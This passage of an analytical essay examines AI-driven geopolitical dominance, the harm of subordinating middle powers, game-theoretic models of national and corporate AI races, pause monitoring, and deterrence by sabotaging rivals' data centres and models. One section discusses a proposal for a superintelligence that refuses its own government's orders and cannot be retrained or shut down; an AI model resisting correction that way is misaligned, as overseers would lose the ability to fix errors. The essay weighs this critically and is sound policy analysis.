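No country is subordinate in this sense yet, though many already depend on technology that a foreign company or government can withdraw. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives examples. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones sent to attack Russian warships lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink satellite service in the area. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of the region at the White House's request. India has to ask France before adding its own weapons to the Rafale fighter jets it bought, because France kept the source code.

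AI extends this kind of dependence. About 90% of the computing power that India uses for AI is on American servers, according to Gupta. South Korea has committed $75 billion to its own AI, but its national model runs on Nvidia chips. In June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, Washington ordered it to stop serving foreigners. A supplier could also slow its service or quietly provide a weaker model, which a customer would find harder to prove than a cut-off.

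The American military also uses the same technology abroad. Gupta describes the war with Iran as the first in which the military used frontier AI on such a scale. In May 2026 the military completed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. This shows that a government can direct commercial AI against another country within a few years of the technology's invention, but not that AI gave the United States an advantage no country could resist.

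Companies' own limits on military use give people abroad little protection. In negotiations with the US Department of War (the Defense Department), Anthropic refused to drop its limits on two uses, which its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* lists as "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons". In an earlier statement, Anthropic said it supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and has never objected to a particular military operation. An Anthropic model could therefore help monitor another country's population without breaching either limit, if American law allowed it.

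The limit on autonomous weapons might protect foreigners, who would likely be most of the targets. But one of Anthropic's general reasons for its exceptions is that today's technology cannot do some things safely and reliably. If that is the objection to autonomous weapons, it will weaken as the technology improves.

A government can also find another supplier. Gupta writes that the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 and that OpenAI stepped in within hours. Anthropic could sue, and an American court temporarily sided with it, but a foreign government that lost its AI in the middle of a war would have no similar remedy. Turning to Chinese suppliers would not solve this problem, because Chinese law requires them to cooperate with the state's security services.

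### Would the leader want to dominate anyone?

A country that is able to dominate others may not want to. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. This precedent is encouraging but weak, because the few bombs the United States had then fell well short of giving it a decisive advantage.

A leader with superintelligence might have even less to gain from conquest. People have historically fought for land, labour and raw materials. Robots could provide the labour, and Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could build in space would gain far more there than by taking over its neighbours. But space could also help an already dominant country make its position permanent. A country with 60% of the world's output might even become dominant if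 it could claim 90% of the solar system's resources.

Much of the new wealth might also arise abroad. AI needs factories, machines, materials and skilled people to produce anything physical, and most of these are outside the United States. Forethought describes American AI teaching workers in Germany to build robots in German factories. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German companies might keep most of the profit. Companies that supply a general-purpose technology have often captured only a small part of its value. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

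This argument holds only if AI companies keep competing and other countries can keep buying access to AI. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices, and American investors could use their profits to buy the German factories. The American government could also stop the sales, at a high cost to its own companies. The argument is therefore strongest for the early years, when American companies still need the world's factories.

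A country can also be relatively weak without its people being poor or unfree. Forethought describes a possible world in which people in middle powers are very rich by today's standards and live without American interference, although their countries have little economic weight. To produce 99% of world output, the United States would have to grow its economy about 300-fold if production elsewhere stayed the same, or about 3,000-fold if production elsewhere grew tenfold. In the second case, the average foreigner would be ten times as rich as today, but the average American would be more than 2,000 times as rich as the average foreigner, compared with about eight times now.

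The income gap might not matter much for daily life. In Jones's model with γ = 2, an American today gets 6 units of wellbeing from each year, someone ten times as rich gets 6.9, and the maximum at any income is 7. If people in the subordinated nations were ten times as rich as Americans are today, nearly all the harm of subordination would have to come from losing power rather than income.

Some who expect overwhelming dominance also want a democracy to have it. Aschenbrenner's essay argues that the free world must win. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* quotes a statement in which Amodei describes using AI to defend the United States and other democracies as existentially important. If China would otherwise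 win the race and dominate everyone, Japan or Poland could be much better off under American leadership.

One strong state could also prevent some disasters that a world of many strong states would not. Forethought acknowledges that its plan to strengthen middle powers could lead to more wars, increase the pressure to hand control to unsafe AI, and make it harder to stop people from making biological weapons.

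However, a democratic leading country's protection is only as dependable as its democracy. A Forethought writer, who lives in Britain and admits bias, thinks that many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one. A single dominant country would also be a single point of failure. If its government had a 1% chance each year of turning against its former allies, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 39%, and by then the allies could do nothing about it.

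The American government's declared aims could justify both hope and fear. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a policy of "American AI dominance", including global dominance through technology exports. Selling AI to other countries is very different from ruling them, and the buyers benefit from the trade. But the title refers to the period when industrial countries pulled far ahead of the others and made colonial conquests with the help of steamships and quinine.

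### An AI that refuses to crush other nations

Forethought proposes that middle powers keep as much economic and military power as they can, mainly by insisting on the same access to frontier AI as American companies have. If this fails, it proposes that they use their remaining influence to have superintelligence designed to always refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The AI would still help the United States grow richer than everyone else.

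The leading nation might lose little by promising not to conquer others. If the United States doesn't want to conquer anyone, it gives up an option it would never use. In return, other nations would cooperate with it economically and would not threaten to attack its data centres or start a nuclear war.

Making the promise binding is much harder. A future US government could retrain the AI, turn it off, train a stronger one without the restriction, change the law or send soldiers to destroy the data centres. The commitment would hold only if the United States could not do any of these things, however hard it tried. It would have to hand military and political power permanently to an AI, which Forethought says might seem "insane" to Americans.

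Other countries would also struggle to check whether the commitment was real. Inspectors could in principle examine how a company trained one system, but they would need to know whether the American government could later use its other AI systems to defeat it. Forethought compares this with predicting "who would win this civil war". It expects any realistic version of the commitment to develop gradually, as governments give increasing control to AI that refuses such orders, with no clear moment when people could no longer take it back.

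An AI that its developer cannot correct is also what safety researchers most want to avoid. If its training had gone slightly wrong, nobody could fix the mistake, and the result could be a permanent loss of human control. The proposal therefore reduces a risk to outsiders by increasing one that everyone shares. Whether a middle power would benefit may depend on whether the AI is reliably aligned, which today's methods cannot establish.

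The rule would be hard to word even if the technology worked. An AI that refused to launch missiles might still help the United States cut off another country's access to AI, buy its largest companies or flood its elections with propaganda. But a rule against all interference would also forbid ordinary diplomacy. Forethought suggests that middle powers also demand equal access to AI, which would cover the loss of access but not the purchase of companies or the propaganda.

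Governments could take smaller steps sooner. They could demand to see the written specifications for how military AI systems should behave, and argue that these systems should obey international law. A leader could easily reverse such rules, but doing so would at least warn other countries. Forethought advises middle powers to start early, because they lose influence as the gap widens.

### How bad would it be?

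In the mildest form of subordination, a country has to accept poor terms. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes deals in which a great power gives a middle power exclusive access to its AI in return for natural resources or manufacturing capacity. A country with something to offer would get better terms than one with nothing. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence for access to American AI, but it used its money and energy to win substantial concessions, and Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

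In more severe cases, the leader makes demands that others cannot refuse. The Carnegie researcher Anton Leicht, in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, imagines a dominant power that wants another country's land, a military base or a resource. Without economic leverage, the targeted country could do very little to resist. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* raises the concern that whole countries could permanently lose the ability to compete in markets and politics. The most severe outcomes are foreign rule, forced labour and mass killing.

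A global planner has to put these harms on the same scale as deaths to compare them with other catastrophes. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the United States dominates the 7.9 billion people who live elsewhere, and each of them loses the same fraction of the value of the rest of their life.

| Loss to each person abroad | Equivalent number of deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1% | 79 million |
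| 10% | 790 million |
| 50% | 3.9 billion |

Small individual losses add up to an enormous total when they affect almost everyone. The higher of the two weights that Saeri and colleagues considered for authoritarian lock-in was 100 million deaths. If that harm were spread evenly over everyone outside the United States, each person would lose a little over 1% of the value of their remaining life. That seems about right for lost bargaining power but far too low for foreign rule with secret police.

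One way to estimate the loss is to ask what risk of death people would accept to avoid it. If someone would take a 10% chance of dying rather than live under foreign rule, then foreign rule is a tenth as bad as death for that person. During the Cold War, people in Western countries argued about an extreme version of this choice. Some said "better dead than red", meaning they preferred nuclear war to communist rule, and peace campaigners reversed the slogan to "better red than dead".

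Governments have also made such choices. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. This suggests that leaders consider subordination very bad. But leaders stand to lose their own power, so they may consider it worse than it would be for ordinary citizens. Tens of millions of people in Eastern Europe lived under governments that Moscow controlled. Most neither fled nor fought, and few can have thought that their lives were not worth living.

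The Cold War choices are also an imperfect guide to AI. Communist rule meant censorship, poverty and political prisons, whereas a country subordinate to an AI power might be rich and govern itself in most matters. On the other hand, Soviet control of Eastern Europe lasted less than 50 years and ended partly because people resisted, while a government with superintelligent surveillance and obedient robot soldiers might never have to give up control.

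Estimates also depend on what subordination is compared with. People in subordinated nations could be rich but powerless. If AI also brought cures for most diseases, their future could be a gain compared with today and still a catastrophe compared with one in which every country controlled some of the AI. A planner would make the first comparison when deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence, and the second when deciding who should control it.

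If the leader is self-interested but not cruel, a loss of 1 to 10% for each person abroad seems a reasonable estimate. A cruel leader could cause a loss close to 100% or even greater, since some lives are worse than death. The average loss therefore depends heavily on how likely the leader is to be cruel, and there is little evidence about how people behave when nobody can ever stop them.

### Domination inside the developer nation

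A president, a few officials or the head of a company might control the developer nation's AI, so the nation may not have the single shared interest assumed so far. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to dominate other states would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. Racing would make this worse, because a government in a hurry would develop the AI in secret and without consulting the public. They conclude that an American project to build superintelligence would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

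A ruler today needs soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, who can all refuse to cooperate. If obedient AI systems did their work, a small group could rule without anyone else's cooperation. Ordinary Americans would then be in much the same position as people abroad, and the relative burden would rise towards 1. It could exceed 1, since a group that had just taken power might repress its own citizens first.

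The possibility that a small group takes over greatly weakens the case for domination from an ordinary citizen's point of view. Suppose each citizen would gain a tenth as much as each foreigner lost if the nation as a whole dominated the world, but would lose as much as foreigners if a small group took over. A takeover risk of 1 in 11, about 9%, would then cancel the citizens' expected gain. Since the gains may be small in a country that is already rich, even a fairly unlikely coup could make the project a bad gamble for its citizens.

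Domination within a country could also make it easier for that country to dominate others. Forethought's main objection to American world dominance is that a normal American government would probably not manage the huge effort needed to stop other countries from copying its technology, since companies would want to sell it and many voters would object. A small group that had already seized control of the country and taken away Americans' freedom could ignore the voters and force the companies to stop selling.

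Citizens of developer nations have some protections that foreigners lack. Americans have elections, courts and a constitution, and the surveillance limit in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War was for their benefit. While these protections hold, subordination mostly harms people abroad, and the citizens of the developer nation have the best chance of preventing it. They also have a selfish reason to try, because a government that builds surveillance systems and robot soldiers for use abroad could also use them at home.

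## Why competing nations accept a catastrophe risk they share

In 1942 American physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. He later settled on a maximum acceptable risk of about three in a million, and the work continued after the calculated risk came out slightly lower. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely, because the physicists might have been using the wrong model. A later hydrogen bomb exploded in a test with two and a half times the power its designers had calculated.

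Compton compared a catastrophe that everyone would share with one that would fall on the losing side. Nations racing to build powerful AI face a similar choice. A nation without rivals would accept only as much extinction risk as its own gains justified, but a nation with a rival also has to consider that holding back could mean subordination. Several mathematical models describe this choice, and their results differ on whether fear of a shared catastrophe can stop a race.

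### How fear of a rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of a race to build AI. Each competitor has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a competitor's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability of avoiding disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

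The model's enmity parameter, e, says how close a rival's victory comes to disaster. At e = 0.4, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain, a competitor considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it would as soon see a disaster as lose. If s is the winner's safety, the expected payoffs are

Winner: s

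Loser: (1 − e)·s

Suppose two nations know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.2. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of about s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)·s. The leader therefore stays ahead only if

s − 0.2 ≤ (1 − e)·s, or s ≤ 0.2/e

The leader picks the highest level of safety that meets this condition.

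| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

The disaster is equally bad in every row and harms both nations equally. The rows differ only in enmity, meaning how much each nation dislikes the other's victory, and that difference is enough to raise the shared risk from zero to 80%. The exact percentages depend on the size of the lead. A leader ahead by 0.8 could maintain full safety at any enmity up to 0.8.

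Sharing the winner's gains makes the race safer. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the competitors valued those causes as much as their own victory, pledging half the prize would halve the effective enmity. In the example, effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the leader's safety would rise from 25% to 50%. Two governments could make a similar promise by treaty, but a winner with a decisive advantage could break it.

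### A catastrophe that fails to deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan looks at the moment when two nations must decide whether to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each nation, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

Nation that deploys first: π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

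Nation that waits: −(1 − π)·D

A nation prefers to go first if the upper line is greater than the lower one. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, leaving V > I/π. The threshold for deploying is therefore the same whether D is a recession or extinction.

With π = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 100, each nation wants to deploy first as soon as AGI is worth more than 1.25. A nation without a rival would wait until AGI was worth 26.25, when the expected gain would cover the danger. Between these two values, both nations would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the other do so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling the damage, D, leaves the lower limit at 1.25 but raises the upper limit to 51.25, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

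Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a nation that holds its fire can expect to survive. The risk of a failed first strike therefore counts only against striking, which discourages a nation from attacking first. In the AGI race, a nation that waits is still exposed to the other side's mistake.

A nation that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has 75%, deploying first seems to lower the risk by five percentage points. With D = 100, that reduction is worth 5, which would justify deploying an AGI with no other value. Both nations can believe that their own AGI is the safer one.

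Tan assumes that a catastrophe harms both nations equally and leaves unequal exposure for later work. But the harm cancels out even when exposure is unequal. If a catastrophe did harm of 100 to one nation and 10 to the other, each nation would still find the same harm on both sides of its comparison. The harm stops cancelling when a nation would suffer more, or less, from its own accident than from its rival's. A loss of control that people stop early, for example, might do most of its damage in the country where it starts. If a nation's own accident would do it harm of 100 and its rival's only 40, it would wait until AGI was worth 16.25, so the danger would deter it again. If the figures were reversed, it would want to go first however little AGI was worth.

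Extinction is an especially weak deterrent once nations are racing to build AI, because it makes no difference to the victims whose AI caused it. It can still be a strong reason to fund safety research or to seek an agreement beforehand.

Tan suggests two remedies. A regulator could require the nation or company that deploys first to put down a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to match the choice of a planner who considers both nations. Nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would help a little. The competitors could also agree to share AGI's value. In the numerical example, promising the second nation about 49% of it would be enough.

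### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. C can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused.

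A state that pauses is less likely to win but still could, because nobody knows exactly what building superintelligence requires. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states when the winner takes everything (W = 1). It also converts C to the enmity scale of the 2016 model, where e = W/(1 + C).

| Uncertainty about the race | A mutual pause is stable if | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if |
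|---|---|---|
| Low | C is at least 1.6 (enmity up to 0.39) | C is at least 8.9 (enmity up to 0.10) |
| Moderate | C is at least 0.8 (enmity up to 0.57) | C is at least 2.2 (enmity up to 0.32) |

When uncertainty is low and enmity is between 0.10 and 0.39, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 0.39, both states race. If winning would bring people no benefit and subordination to a rival would reduce the value of their lives by 10% or less, pausing is the self-interested choice even if the rival races. This no longer holds if subordination would reduce that value by 50%.

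The two models reach opposite conclusions about the size of the catastrophe mainly because they make different assumptions about a state that waits. In Tan's model, a state that waits is certain to lose, and its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the rival might pause too, and a state that pauses alone still wins 18% of the time when uncertainty is low. As that 18% shrinks towards zero, the size of catastrophe (C) needed to make a state pause alone grows without limit, which is Tan's result.

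Timing also matters, because an agreement may be much easier to reach before a race begins. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. Tan compares this with a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race. They find that cooperation can be stable at that point if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

The two models also predict different reactions to a smaller disaster. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to change little, because the winner would still take everything. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become more likely as governments come to see a loss of control as more damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the international AI safety summit of 2023 as signs that this is happening.

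Those events show growing concern, but not that any government would give up a lead. Continued racing doesn't refute the argument for a pause either, because racing is one of the two stable outcomes over much of the range. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The team's assumption that a pause removes all danger favours that conclusion, since a pause that left some risk would be worth less.

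A large gap between the states can also leave a cautious leader facing a rival that prefers to take the risk. Suppose the leader is ahead by twice the ground it would lose by pausing. With low uncertainty, it would win 82% of the time even if it paused and its rival raced, so it should pause. But the follower has so little chance of winning safely that it keeps racing until C reaches 3.9.

### A problem of trust

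Katzke and Futerman argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather pause if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it isn't sure. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

One argument against racing to build superintelligence starts from the assumption that motivates the race, that superintelligence could defeat any army. If so, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it, and a rival expecting permanent defeat would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. Even a winner could lose its own democracy. The argument concludes that a well-informed state would rather not race, even if it were likely to win.

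The table illustrates such a dilemma using Roussel and colleagues' payoffs for two equal states, with W = 1, C = 3 and low uncertainty.

| Own choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

A state in this position should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 48% likely to pause too. That threshold would be 79% if C were 2 and 20% if C were 5. A state that fears the catastrophe more therefore needs less confidence that its rival will pause.

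Katzke and Futerman think inspections could create trust between competing nations. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to have few connections to the rest of the economy, like the weapons that states have successfully inspected. This is doubtful if companies build superintelligence with the same chips that serve their customers. Inspectors would then have to check how each data centre was using its chips.

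Trust may also weaken as a pause goes on. The economist Li Gan makes this point in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), using a model of two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond the longer the pause lasted.

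More intensive monitoring can make up for the lost time until it costs more than the agreement is worth, which happens after about 19 months in Gan's main example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. By comparison, Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pausing for five years. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so these durations are a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. But in any pause, the time available to respond would shrink if both sides kept adding chips.

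Similar countries would find it even harder to agree. Even at the start, a follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the monitoring cost in the main example.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

A competitor may go too fast because it ignores the harm it could do to others or because it wants to win. A second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), tries to separate these two causes. Its model has three companies instead of nations, and covers the period from when AI automates AI engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

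Each of the three companies decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Moving faster brings profits sooner and improves a company's chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe would destroy all three businesses, but each company considers only the danger to its own. Under a common rule, all three move at the speed that is best for them as a group.

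| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it creates, but the prize remains | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one speed | 69 months | 6% |

Removing both causes, the prize and the uncounted danger, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The prize accounts for 91% of this reduction if Gan removes it first and 39% if Gan removes it second, for an average of 65%. The order matters because each cause makes the other worse. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the prize's average share falls to 44% and uncounted danger becomes the larger cause.

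These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that the companies would use half their computing power for research, so the large role of the prize partly follows from the speed Gan assumed. The model can't reproduce that speed if the full-speed risk is below about 12%.

The distinction still applies to nations, with uncounted danger corresponding to harm that falls abroad and the prize to an outcome that only the winner enjoys. If governments behaved like these companies, persuading each to count all the danger it created would lower the risk from 75% to 33%, still far above the 6% under a common rule. The prize could matter even more to governments than to companies, because a government that loses might expect to be ruled by its rival, while a company that loses a market does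 not.

In the model, restraint by one company alone has a limited effect. If one company slows to the common-rule speed, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Safety requirements also help less than expected, because companies respond by racing harder. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same requirement and a common speed, it would be 4%.

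Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can lower the risk but gives no company a reason to slow down.

### Domestic limits that make the world less safe

Gan's two-country model shows how some rules that a government sets for its own companies to reduce the danger could backfire. With no foreign rival, the leading country has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if it develops AI at full speed. A ceiling on the monthly risk lowers this to 65%, and a rule that researchers may use only older AI models to develop new ones lowers it to 68%.

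When the follower keeps racing, both rules raise the global risk. The next table compares them with two other limits.

| What the leader does | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Sets a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
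| Spends 5% of computing power on research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the older-model rule slow the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is most capable and the danger each month is highest. This gives the follower time to almost catch up. Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader, so the world has two very dangerous projects at once instead of one. Limits that slow the leader throughout avoid much of this problem.

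The middle column also assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, for example by intervening against it. In the last column, the follower continues to the end by itself. There, the two harmful rules no longer raise the global risk, but the pause and the steady limit reduce it much less. The lowest figures in the table therefore depend on one country being able to stop another's AI programme. That power would protect everyone from the follower's accidents but could also leave other nations subordinate.

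In this model, a domestic safety rule cuts the global risk by half or more if it is well designed and raises it if it is badly designed. The common objection that such rules only help foreign rivals is therefore too simple.

A mutual pause does better than any of these. If both countries paused for 24 months while continuing safety research, the global risk would be 7% provided the first to finish ended the danger, and 79% otherwise.

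### The most reckless competitor

Some governments may care much more about winning than others. In Polborn's model, each competitor chooses how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology, and the loosest restrictions determine the risk for everyone. A government that is stricter than its rival therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. It does better by copying the rival, so all competitors end up with the same restrictions. Only the most reckless government's preferences determine how strict those restrictions can be.

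In one version of the model, a catastrophe does 1 unit of harm to each of two nations, and a 1% increase in a nation's strength improves its odds of winning by about 3%. If both nations value winning at 0.01 units, the safest stable outcome has less than a 1% chance of catastrophe. If one values winning at 0.5 units while the other still values it at 0.01, that chance rises to 23%. On these assumptions, persuading the more cautious government to care even more about safety would not lower the risk.

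The result depends on the claim that only the least restricted AI creates danger. In Gan's model of companies, each developer adds some risk of its own, so restraint by one developer helps somewhat.

This difference also changes how additional competitors affect the risk. Polborn finds that a race between two is the most dangerous if competitors value winning less than survival, because a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals. In the 2016 model, by contrast, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two competitors to 83% with five when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the leader is usually less far ahead. A middle power therefore can't tell from these models whether its own frontier project would make the world safer.

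Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can speed up or slow down at any time, and each can respond to what it sees the other doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Danger begins when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

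In the simplest case, the danger is a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. Two thresholds then separate three kinds of behaviour:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and keeping pace with safety research is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, only keeping pace is stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can (g = 0.9), the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make the companies slow down.

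A greater danger can therefore prevent a race, contrary to Tan's result. The results differ because a company that slows down here doesn't lose for good. Its rival can slow down too, and either can start again if the other breaks away. Rivalry helps in one respect. A higher β lowers the first threshold, because the more each company's progress hurts the other, the less both gain from racing together.

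This kind of restraint depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. If a company can develop a stronger model in secret, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes keeping pace harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China. Governments hide military projects more carefully than companies hide products, so restraint between governments would probably be more fragile.

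### Nations that are exposed but not racing

All these models leave out countries that would suffer from a catastrophe but have no part in the race. Tan's planner adds up only the two competitors' losses. The United States and China have about 21% of the world's people, so a planner counting everyone's losses would find nearly five times as much harm. In the earlier example with D = 100, the threshold value at which deployment becomes worthwhile would rise from 51 to about 235 if other countries gained nothing from AGI. If they gained a great deal, the threshold could be much lower.

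Gan's common rule has the same limitation. It is best for the three companies but ignores the benefits to their customers and the losses of everyone else, so the 69 months are not an estimate of how slowly the world as a whole should want the companies to go.

A country that can't win the race and expects to fare equally badly under either winner gains nothing from the race and faces more danger because of it. In the two-player example with an enmity of 0.8, the competitors accept a 75% chance of disaster because each hopes to avoid the other's victory. A bystander that doesn't care which of them wins would want full safety from both.

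Many countries outside the AI race care who wins it, and an ally such as Japan or Poland might encourage the United States to race. These countries would therefore not unite in favour of caution.

An agreement between the competitors might not protect other countries. If the United States and China divided the prize almost equally, each would have less reason to rush, and the risk of a shared catastrophe would fall. But the other 79% of the world's people could still be subordinate to two powerful countries instead of one. None of the models discussed here includes a player who can't win the race but can influence it, for example by withholding chipmaking machines, helping to inspect data centres or paying for a pause.

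## How harm abroad comes back to the developer nation

Countries that can't win the AI race can still make winning less worthwhile. They can attack the developer nation's data centres, stop selling it chips, buy less from it or demand compensation. Through these reactions, some of the harm abroad also hurts the country that caused it.

Suppose a disaster does all its damage outside the United States. The American relative burden is then zero at first. If foreign reactions cost Americans about $4.40 for every $100 of damage abroad, the relative burden rises to 1. Even then, a U.S. government that paid for all the prevention itself would spend too little. Foreign reactions change the government's decision only if it foresees them, so a believable threat beforehand matters more than revenge after the disaster.

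### Sabotage by a threatened rival

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. That superpower would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project first. If both sides expect this, neither tries for dominance. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

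The attacks could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it.

Recent wars have shown how exposed data centres are. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating. The buildings also housed Yandex's supercomputers, which ran on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. In March of that year, Iranian drones had struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Six months later,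 Amazon gave up on restoring data stored only at two of the sites. Insurance costs in the Gulf have risen, and a planned ten-square-mile AI campus in the Emirates is reportedly under review.

However, these attackers were already at war, so the strikes are poor evidence that a country would start a war over AI. Most of Amazon's customers also used backups to resume work elsewhere, and a government building superintelligence would presumably keep backups too.

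### Would the threat stop anyone?

*Refining MAIM* (2025) is the most detailed criticism of the proposal. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI agrees that states will respond if a rival tries to develop superintelligence, but doubts that threats of sabotage would deter the rival. Deterrence needs a clear limit that the other side can't evade and outsiders can monitor. The threatening state must be able and willing to act, and the harm it threatens must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain.

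Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, a stage he expects to last months and to be visible from outside. MIRI replies that this stage might pass faster, and that a state waiting for it would be reacting at the last possible moment. Companies also automate their research gradually, so there may be no particular day when they cross the line. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering.

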